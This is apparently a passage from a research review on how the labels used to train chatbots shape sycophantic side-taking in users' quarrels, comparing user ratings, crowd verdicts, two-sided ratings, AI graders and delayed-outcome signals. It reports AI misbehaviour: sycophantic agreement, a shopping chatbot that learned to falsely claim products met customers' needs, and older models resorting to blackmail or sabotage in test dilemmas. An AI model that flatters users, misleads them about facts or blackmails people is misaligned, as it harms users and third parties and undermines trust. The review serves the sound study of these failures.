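Yao and colleagues tested factual knowledge, but one of their results may also apply to quarrels. When the user made a claim before the question, or objected afterwards without naming another answer, models changed loosely held answers most often. When the user did name a different answer, though, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. In the formula, too, a given reward gap changes a model's behaviour most when the model is undecided, and hardly at all when it nearly always does the same thing. A message about a dinner gives a model little basis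 for a firm view of who was at fault, so the user's version of events and the model's training probably both affect its answer more than they would for a trivia question.

Training on scores from another AI model can also make a chatbot more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony instructions favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values.

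After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and for supportiveness it reached 6 points. The effects are modest, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce them. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Even so, the result complicates Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that supervision by rules or by other models could avoid annotators' biases, because a developer who tells an AI judge to reward support may get much the same bias without any user ratings.

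The third camp is right that models can learn to take sides without user ratings. This explains why a model might start with high odds of side-taking, but it doesn't show that ratings have no effect on those odds. The starting model cannot explain why Meta's three versions behaved differently, because they shared it, and it doesn't explain well why GPT-4o changed suddenly within one update. User ratings probably strengthen a tendency that models already have. How much they strengthen it in quarrels is unknown, because none of these studies compared verdicts on an absent person before and after training on real users' ratings.

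## Labels from outsiders, the other party and written principles

Annotators can read the dinner message without taking it personally, but they see only the user's account. A developer could instead ask a crowd or the partner to judge the quarrel, or write principles for how a model should behave and have another model grade replies against them. None of these labels depends on whether the user enjoyed the reply, but each has its own biases.

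### Crowd verdicts

Readers who comment on an r/AmITheAsshole post choose one of five verdicts: the writer was wrong, the other person was, both were, neither was, or the post leaves out too much to tell. They also vote on one another's comments, and after about 18 hours the forum gives the post the verdict of the top-voted comment. A developer could use these verdicts as labels by having a model reply to each post and rewarding it for blaming whoever the forum blamed.

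Unlike a thumbs-up, such a label records what uninvolved readers think of the writer's conduct. But it can be used to score only the reply's verdict, so a gentle reply and a contemptuous one get the same reward if they reach the same verdict.

The best of the five verdicts on the dinner message is probably that the message leaves out too much. Reply B's question about the partner implies the same. But Cheng and colleagues built their tests from posts on which the forum had reached a clear verdict for or against the writer. A developer who chose training data the same way would discard the posts most like the dinner message, and the model would mostly practice assigning blame, with very little practice in admitting that it can't tell.

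Forum members also clear writers more often than they blame them. A model could therefore match most verdicts by telling every writer they did nothing wrong, unless the developer balanced the two kinds of post.

The top-voted comment may not represent what readers think, because early votes influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a single upvote as soon as they appeared, which raised their final scores by about 25% on average. On r/AmITheAsshole, a confident early comment could gain a similar lead and decide the verdict.

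Many quarrels are also naturally divisive, as Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) concluded in *Scruples* after collecting 625,000 judgments of 32,000 real anecdotes from the forum. If 55% of readers blame the partner and 45% blame the user, a single verdict records only that the partner is to blame. A developer who kept the percentages could reward replies that say reasonable people disagree.

The verdicts also reflect the norms of people who read an English-language forum and enjoy judging strangers. Many of them would think an adult may leave any dinner where someone insults them. A family that considers it a serious offence to leave the table before one's elders might blame the partner even after hearing about the insult. A developer could recruit crowds from several countries, but would then have to decide which crowd's verdict applies to a user who hasn't said where they live.

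People who post on the forum have also asked strangers to judge them, whereas the dinner user only described a bad evening. Rewarding a model for reaching the right verdict could teach it to judge people who just wanted someone to talk to.

There is little evidence on whether such training works. The language models that Lourie and colleagues tested had difficulty predicting verdicts on full anecdotes and did much better on simplified situations. Models have improved so much since then that prediction is probably no longer the main obstacle. The closest test of training used Cheng and colleagues' small Llama model, which was trained on people's replies rather than the forum's verdicts. Nobody has tested how a chatbot trained on verdicts would treat a distressed user.

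### Asking both people

The partner can supply what the crowd lacks. For the dinner, a two-sided labelling protocol could work as follows:

1. The researchers recruit couples who remember the same quarrel and interview each person alone, excluding any couple where either interview suggests violence or coercion.
2. Each person separately writes the message they would send to a chatbot. The user writes about the unexplained exit. The partner writes that, while the user was in the kitchen, the user's father called them a freeloader in front of everyone.
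3. A model writes replies A, B and C from the user's message alone, because that is all a chatbot would see in real use.
4. The user and the partner each rate the three replies.
5. Outsiders rate the replies after reading the user's message, then rate them again after reading both.

The table shows what the couple's ratings might look like on a seven-point scale. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | User | Partner | Average with nine users for every partner | Average with both sides counted equally | Lower of the two ratings |
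|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blames the partner) | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.50 | 3.50 | 1.0 |
| B (comforts and asks) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.45 | 5.25 | 5.0 |
| C (blames the user) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.0 |

Reply A narrowly wins if nine in ten raters are on the user's side, but it loses heavily if both sides count equally. Thumbs-up data is even more lopsided because it includes no ratings from partners.

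Bridging algorithms make this correction automatically by rewarding content that people on opposing sides both rate well. The best-known one chooses which Community Notes, the fact-checking notes written by users of X (formerly Twitter), appear under a post. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Birdwatch*, which was the project's original name. The algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

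rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

Here μ is the overall average, i_rater is how generous the rater is, and the two f terms are positions on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of the f terms is positive and raises the predicted rating. The i_note term is the part of a note's appeal that shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and X shows a note only if i_note is high enough.

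Suppose the user is at +1 on the scale, the partner is at −1, and both rate equally generously. Reply A's ratings of 6 and 1 break down into a shared score of 3.5 and a lean of 2.5 towards the user. Reply B has a shared score of 5.25 and a lean of 0.25. A developer who trained on the shared score would favour B, no matter how many more users than partners gave ratings.

In survey experiments, people who saw a misleading post with a note chosen by this method agreed with the post less than people who saw it without a note. Approval from both sides can therefore be a useful sign of quality. But X's algorithm infers raters' leanings from the many notes they judge. A couple would rate replies to only one or two quarrels, so the researchers would have to tell the algorithm who was on which side. Many misleading posts also contain a factual error that anyone can check, but the dinner user's message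 may contain none.

Research on drafting statements that a group can agree on comes closer to training a chatbot in this way. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked people to write their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted statements meant to win the whole group's approval, and the participants rated them. The researchers trained a reward model to predict each person's rating, then combined the predictions to choose the statement with the broadest appeal. Participants preferred the chosen statements to the best opinion written by a group member more than 65% of the time.

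Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement, and those members were more likely to disagree with it. When a user talks to a model about a quarrel, the other party's opinion is left out too, but nobody asks them afterwards whether they agree with the response.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied a later version of the system with 5,734 people. The system revised its statements after group members criticised them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. The most successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority.

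These studies show that a model can learn from the ratings of people who disagree without producing something that only one side likes. However, the model had read everyone's opinion before it wrote. A chatbot that hears only from the dinner user can't mention the father's insult, however its developer trained it. At best, it learns to allow for the possibility that something like that happened. Participants were also trying to agree on a public question, not seeking comfort after a humiliating evening.

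### What a hearing changes in the label

Bridging favours replies that avoid a verdict, even when a verdict is deserved. Suppose the partner had no reason to leave and does this every month. The partner would presumably still give reply A a low rating, even though A is now fair, so B would win again and the user would get another sympathetic question.

Outsiders who read both accounts can make this distinction, because they don't need the partner to agree. In the earlier example, 90 users describe a partner leaving without explanation. Fifty of those partners had no good reason to leave, and the other 40 had just been insulted. An annotator who heard only from the users might choose A over B all 90 times, but a fair annotator who also heard from the partners would choose A 50 times and B 40 times.

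This may not change the trained model much. The chatbot will receive the same kind of message in all 90 cases, so the reward model learns an average preference for A of 50 to 40. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.22. With β at 0.05, a model that began by writing A half the time would end up writing A, and so blaming the partner, in about 99% of its replies, even though the annotators were fair and fully informed.

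The trouble is that a choice between two replies doesn't record how much better one is. If the annotators gave scores, they might put A one point above B when the partner deserved the blame and two points below it when the partner didn't. Averaged over the 90 messages, A would score

(50 × 1 − 40 × 2) / 90 = −0.33

compared with B. A reward model trained to predict these scores would favour B. A developer who goes to the trouble of collecting both accounts should therefore ask for scores, and should ask specifically how much harm an unfair verdict would do.

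Two-sided labels would be expensive, and the couples who volunteered would be unusual, since two people who agree to fill in a questionnaire about the same fight probably get on better than most people who complain to a chatbot do with the person they complain about. A company also couldn't collect these labels from ordinary conversations, because contacting the partner would reveal what the user had said in private.

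A cheaper method would have two groups of outsiders read the dinner message, one imagining themselves as the user and the other as the partner, much as Stillwell and Baumeister had people identify with one character in a story. The developer would then reward replies that both groups rated well. This should counteract raters' sympathy for whichever person they identify with, but neither group would know about the insult.

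### AI graders and written principles

A developer can also write down how the model should behave and have another model judge replies against those principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave a model a conversation, two replies and a principle from a short list, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. They used its answers as preference labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Unlike the user, an AI grader has no personal stake in a quarrel, and it can label thousands of them in an afternoon. Its labels depend heavily on what the principles say and how the grader interprets them.

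In its current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Anthropic also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them rely on it, and to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping them find other support in their life. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell says Claude can tell someone something hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh, because doing so is a way of caring for them.

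The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), asked the model to act as a "firm sounding board" for people who wanted feedback, rather than a sponge that hands out praise. Its guidance on delusions and mania told the model to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might cause distress. This is close to the distinction between replies B and A, although OpenAI had in mind people with beliefs such as that newscasters can read their minds.

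OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. Most of the old style guidance is gone, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains the default. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected, who could include the partner.

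In the new Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind. OpenAI considers a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants a threat to that person's agency.

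Both companies' principles favour reply B for the original dinner message, but they are less clear once the user objects. In the 2025 Spec, a frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides, and the approved reply agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. The 2026 rule about explicit requests seems to allow the same. A grader applying only the principle about perspective could then reward either a reply that explores why the evening hurt so much, which would be reasonable, or one that declares the partner selfish, which would not.

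The coerced woman's letter raises a similar problem. A grader who emphasised her agency might reward a model for writing the apology she asked for, while one who emphasised harm would reward it for declining. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This criticism is serious for quarrels, because a grader needs the most help where the principles conflict.

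A written principle also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. Those scores cover everything from honesty to violent content, so compliance in conversations about partners could be higher or much lower.

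### Anthropic's guidance study

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance gives the most detailed account of using an AI grader against side-taking. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 after removing repeat users. A classifier found 37,657 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of them.

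Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic in each conversation, based on whether it was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships came up more often than spirituality, making up 12% of guidance conversations and roughly a third of the sycophantic ones.

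Anthropic attributes this partly to pushback, which is more common in relationship conversations than elsewhere (21% against 15%) and goes with twice the rate of sycophancy (18% against 9%). But the difference in how often people push back can explain very little of the 16-point gap between the relationship rate and the overall rate. Six extra conversations in every hundred, each with a nine-point higher risk, would raise the relationship rate by only about half a percentage point. Pushback may have a stronger effect when users discuss a partner, but it seems more likely that most of the gap comes from something else, such as the user's one-sided account or Claude's attempts to be empathetic.

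To train newer models, Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude give in, such as users criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic then wrote synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns and had Claude produce two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed the constitution. In the dinner example, the user might respond to reply B with a list of every other time the partner had embarrassed them, and the grader would check whether Claude kept an open mind about that evening in its next reply.

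Anthropic then stress-tested the new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and had the new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This makes it harder to change course, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Both new models also improved across the other kinds of guidance, which the scenarios hadn't covered.

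A user's own account often contains evidence against their conclusion, and one example suggests that a model can improve by learning to notice it, even without hearing the other side. A user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

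Anthropic says it can't make causal claims about the new training data because many other things changed between the models and it had no version trained without the scenarios. It also relied on Claude to grade Claude, although staff checked a small subset by hand. If Claude tends to overlook a subtle form of side-taking, such as treating the user's guess about someone's motive as fact, the training grader wouldn't penalise it and the test might not detect it. Choosing conversations in which older models had failed also favours a newer model, which may fail in different ones.

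The tests also don't show whether a model that halved its sycophancy replaced reply A with reply B or with something closer to reply C. The classifier looked for excessive agreement, and Anthropic didn't publish a matching figure for unfair criticism of the user. With a sample of the new replies, outsiders could settle this in a few days by marking which person, if anyone, each reply blamed.

### Whether the training carries over

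Anthropic built its scenarios from the same kinds of failure that it later tested, so the result calls for caution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, in which older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it behaved well reduced the misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

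A smaller set of conversations improved the test results as much as the largest set of dilemmas, which was 28 times its size, and did better on an audit of broader misbehaviour. In each conversation, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight asked for advice, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution. Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its reply to fit. This step was essential, because the misbehaviour rate was 19% without it.

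This is encouraging for quarrels because the useful training consisted of advice to people, and guidance about a partner is also advice. It suggests that a developer should teach a model why hearing one account limits what it can conclude, not just reward it for asking about the other person. A model that had learned only to ask might ask the coerced woman about her boyfriend's point of view. But Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and similar acts by a model working on its own, so we can't infer from their results that Claude also became fairer to absent partners.

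They also found that their existing preference model worked poorly for judging the dilemmas. Choosing training examples by its scores worked even worse than having a model check that Claude had behaved well. They think the preference model wasn't well calibrated on what behaviour was appropriate. An AI grader could have the same problem with quarrels, where people often disagree about which reply is appropriate.

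The improvement in the other areas of guidance Anthropic studied is encouraging, but people asked Claude what to do in all of those conversations. The study's definition of guidance excludes someone who vents without asking for advice, as the dinner user did.

A better test would train two copies of the same model, one with the relationship scenarios and one without. Researchers would then give both copies quarrels unlike those in the scenarios, such as disputes between colleagues, messages in other languages and long venting sessions. Telling each quarrel once from each side, as ELEPHANT does, would show whether the trained copy had become fairer or had only learned to resist pushback. Using another company's model and some people as graders would reduce the risk of Claude scoring its own habits as correct.

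### Cold outsiders and dangerous partners

People who defend user ratings can object that outsiders lose nothing by rewarding a cold reply, because they don't have to live with it. Isley and colleagues' participants liked Reddit users' criticism much better once a model had softened its wording, so a developer who copied outsiders' replies without softening them would probably get an unpleasant chatbot. People in trouble might stop using it or turn to one that flatters them.

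This is a good objection to letting outsiders judge everything, but it is weaker if they judge only whether a reply is fair to both people, while users say whether they felt understood. The two scores would train separate reward models, much as Meta separates hearts from helpfulness and safety. The second score requires caution because people tend to think that those who agree with them have listened better. AI graders don't necessarily prevent coldness either. Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long on AI labels could become harsh or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts.

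Abuse is harder for outsiders to judge because controlling behaviour can often be recognised only as a pattern. An outsider who reads about one incident may see a worried boyfriend and a girlfriend who won't share her location. The person describing the abuse may also blame herself, and a crowd that takes her account at face value could agree that she should apologise.

Hearing the other party's account can also mislead labellers. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd uses the term DARVO for a common response to an accusation, in which the accused person denies it, attacks the accuser, and reverses the roles of victim and offender. In *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender* (2020), Harsey and Freyd had people read accounts of abuse. Those who also read a DARVO response from the perpetrator found the victim less believable and more responsible for the abuse. In a second experiment, people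 who had learned about DARVO beforehand found the perpetrator less believable. Labellers would therefore need to learn about the tactic before reading a second account.

Bridging would be even worse. A controlling boyfriend would give a low rating to any reply that called his behaviour controlling, and a high one to the letter in which his girlfriend promises to comply. If she believed everything was her fault, she might rate the letter highly too. The algorithm would then treat the two sides as agreeing and reward the letter, even though it was the reply that left her least safe.

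Researchers should therefore exclude couples at the first sign of coercion, even though this will exclude some harmless ones. Excluding a harmless couple loses one training example, but including an abusive one gives the abuser a say in how a model answers people like his victim. If the model were trained only on the remaining quarrels, however, its training data would contain hundreds of cases where it was right to ask about the other person's reasons and none where asking was dangerous. The developer would have to add cases of abuse back in, labelled by people who work with survivors. These labellers could apply the criteria that Chang and colleagues used to judge replies to the woman who wanted to apologise.

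## Labels based on later outcomes

Anyone who labels a reply straight away has to guess its effects. A developer could instead wait a few weeks and ask the dinner user whether they talked to their partner, whether they regret anything they said, and whether the advice still seems good. These delayed-outcome labels are worth waiting for only if they differ from ratings given at the time. Several experiments have followed people for long enough to compare the two.

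### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

The most relevant evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers ran four experiments on how a sycophantic AI affects people's relationships before the one in which people chose among three AIs.

In the first study, 228 people rated how much they would want different kinds of support with a personal problem, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (recognition of their strengths) from a person than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical information from each. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored higher on both kinds of support that people in the first study mostly wanted from someone close to them, by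 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for esteem support.

In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). A user in the dinner example who feels this way might be less likely to talk to their partner about the evening. But participants imagined talking to someone they would go to for advice, not necessarily the person they had a problem with.

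The fourth experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, some of whom used no AI. The others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. Participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it as the weeks passed.

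Yet they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people than participants who used the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. A developer who used the ratings given after each conversation as labels would train the model to be more sycophantic, while one who used satisfaction with those dealings would favour the neutral AI.

The difference in satisfaction is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The comparison also can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Participants spent as much time with other people, and felt about as understood by them, whichever AI they used. The researchers didn't ask participants' friends and relatives about the three weeks, so the study does not show whether the people participants discussed were worse off.

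### What happens when people follow the advice

A reply can affect a quarrel only if the user acts on it, and many people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot. Even among people who considered their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice.

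Following the advice did not make people better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but two to three weeks later there was no difference. Talking about something painful can evidently lower people's mood briefly without lasting harm. People can therefore underrate a reply in the moment as well as overrate it, and they might underrate reply B's question about the partner more than reply A's verdict.

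Luettgau and colleagues did not vary whether the model took the user's side, and they measured only the user's well-being. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more. They caution that people who invite flattery may also be more likely to follow advice. If the flattery itself makes people follow advice, advice that takes the user's side would be both more popular and more likely to lead to action.

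How much ratings change over time seems to depend on what people liked at first. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how much they tried to befriend the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in the relationship. In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions as more engaging than the more distant ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. The friendlier versions did not improve people's emotional or social health, although users became more attached to them.

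Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. That is a good reason to ask users again after a few weeks, but it may not apply to side-taking, because the sycophantic AI in the three-week study remained more popular than the others. People may tire of a chatbot that acts like a friend sooner than of one that agrees with them.

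### Asking users again

The simplest way to get a delayed label is to ask the user a follow-up question. A company could ask the user in the dinner example a week later whether they had talked to their partner, and a month later whether they regretted anything they had said or done since the conversation with the AI. It could then show them the original reply and ask them to rate it again.

A second rating can differ from the first because the user has become used to the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships once a day for five days. Some used a model that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations, and others used one that did not. How competent, useful and close to them people found the model depended more on repeated use than on the information it had. A fall from one group's first rating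 to its second might therefore have nothing to do with the advice, so a company should give different replies to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' later ratings.

Social media companies have more experience with this than AI companies do. Their recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, originally relied heavily on clicks and other engagement. Many companies later added surveys, such as Facebook's question about whether a post was worth the user's time, but the systems still depend in large part on clicks and similar measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which used surveys about individual posts or videos.

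Few users answer a given survey, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful when averaged over many posts. In a 15-day test, Facebook added to its ranking a prediction of whether people would say a political post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

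Results can also reverse over time. YouTube reduced its recommendations of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks. After three months, they were watching more than a comparison group. When Facebook removed some of its quality checks for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A chatbot company might likewise abandon a model that sides with users less too soon if the test lasts only two weeks. However, both examples measure how much people used a product, which is a poor guide to whether advice was fair to someone else.

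The wording of the question also affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that people often answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Similarly, the dinner user might say that reply A was helpful to them but admit a month later that it was unfair to their partner. Platforms also struggle to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that satisfied users would still give different answers.

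After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain in the announcement how it would measure this or how long it would wait. These details matter because, in the three-week study, users' satisfaction with the sycophantic AI lasted while their satisfaction with other people was lower. A company could therefore keep OpenAI's promise and still train its model to take the user's side.

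### Showing raters the consequences first

Another approach is to simulate the consequences of advice instead of waiting for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLHS*, which stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. They observe that a rater who judges advice immediately is relying on a prediction of how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can change that prediction.

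Let s be a possible state of the world and U(s) the benefit the user will get if s is true, given what they decide to do. In simplified form, the rater's immediate judgment and the judgment with hindsight are

foresight value = Σ b(s)·U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s)·U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after reading the reply, and P(s) is the probability according to a separate model of the world. A reply can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading to a better decision, as long as the world model doesn't take its predictions from the reply.

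Suppose reply A leads the dinner user to send their partner an angry message. The message does 1 unit of good if the partner left for no reason and 3 units of harm if someone had just insulted the partner. Reply A has made the user 95% sure that there was no reason, so the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80. But in the earlier example, 40 of the 90 partners who left without explanation had just been insulted. With those proportions, the hindsight value is (50 × 1 − 40 × 3)/90, or −0.78.

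Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that helped people shop, choose a restaurant or pick a course. For shopping, it worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't.
2. After reading the chatbot's answers, the customer buys a product or decides not to buy anything.
3. The world model shows the customer what happened, for example that the television they bought lacks the 8K resolution they needed.
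4. The customer compares this conversation with another one and picks the better service.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

They also trained a chatbot without the third step, so that customers chose before learning the outcome. As training went on, customers became more satisfied while making worse purchases. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met customers' requirements when they didn't. With the third step included, satisfaction and purchase quality both improved.

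Large language models simulated the customers during training, and 200 people then tried the finished shopping chatbots. Each person rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. In the table, benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate choices | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
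|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal for the chatbot that misled people and the one that served them well, so an ordinary thumbs-up would hardly have distinguished the two. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect bad advice when users depend on the chatbot for facts.

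A quarrel is harder to simulate because the simulator would need facts that the user left out. The researchers gave each product a fixed list of features, but no such list exists for what happened at the dinner. If the world model treated the user's message as accurate, it would assign about the same probability as the user to the partner having had no reason to leave, so its hindsight value for reply A would also be about 0.80. The method prevents the chatbot's reply from distorting the label, but the user's own account can still distort it.

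A developer could reduce this problem by simulating several versions of the dinner, some with an insult and some without, and showing the rater what happens in each. The results would depend on how often the simulated partners had a good reason. Researchers could estimate that frequency from couples in which both partners described the same quarrel, as in the two-sided labelling protocol. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold over many stages, as they do in a relationship.

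### Predicting outcomes from early signals

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from economics for estimating a long-term effect before anyone can observe it. The method combines several early signals, called surrogates, into one prediction of the later outcome. It uses two datasets. The first contains both early signals and later outcomes, which researchers use to work out how well each signal predicts the outcome. The second comes from an experiment that has recorded only the early signals so far.

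For a quarrel, the signals might be whether the user talked to their partner within two days and whether they sent an accusing message. Suppose a company has followed some consenting users for two months. Those who talked were 30 percentage points more likely to end up on good terms with their partner, and those who sent an accusing message were 20 points less likely, with the other signal held fixed. The company then randomly gives new users reply A or reply B. Reply B makes 10% more of them talk and 5% fewer send an accusing message. The predicted effect of B compared with A is

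0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.04

or 4 more couples in every 100 on good terms. The numbers are invented. A company could also include thumbs-ups among the signals, and they would count against a reply if they turned out to predict worse outcomes.

The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. Users must receive the replies at random, or for reasons the researchers can adjust for. The reply must affect the later outcome only through the early signals. The signals must also predict the outcome equally well in both datasets.

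Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised participants' employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They predicted this result from Riverside's early data alone, using three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to later employment. The method predicted an increase of 1.1 points from three months of data and 6.1 points from 18 months. If they had assumed that the effect over those 18 months would last, they would have predicted 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure.

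The method can therefore work well, but only with the right signals over a long enough period. Nobody has established which signals predict how a quarrel turns out. The second assumption is also doubtful, because reply A might leave the user with a lasting belief that their partner is selfish, which might affect the relationship long after the first two days without changing either signal. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. Building one for AI advice would require running the first of those long-term studies.

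Training a model on the prediction could also make the prediction less accurate. If the model earned reward whenever users said they had talked to their partner, it could learn to push people into conversations before they were ready. Talking would then predict a good outcome less well than it did in the original data. A company would have to keep following some users until their final outcomes were known to check that its index still worked.

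### How many answers a company would need

Suppose that half of the users who receive reply A make up with the other person within a month, and that reply B would raise this to 55%. The number of answers needed for each kind of reply is approximately

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the base rate of 0.5 and d is the difference of 0.05. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 1,570 answers for each kind of reply, or 3,140 in total. If 10% of users answer the follow-up question, the company needs about 31,000 conversations.

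By comparison, the company could detect a 60–40 preference between two replies with about 200 side-by-side choices. Outcomes are much noisier than preferences because many things besides the reply affect whether two people make up. If the true difference in outcomes were 2 points instead of 5, it would need more than six times as many conversations, or nearly 200,000.

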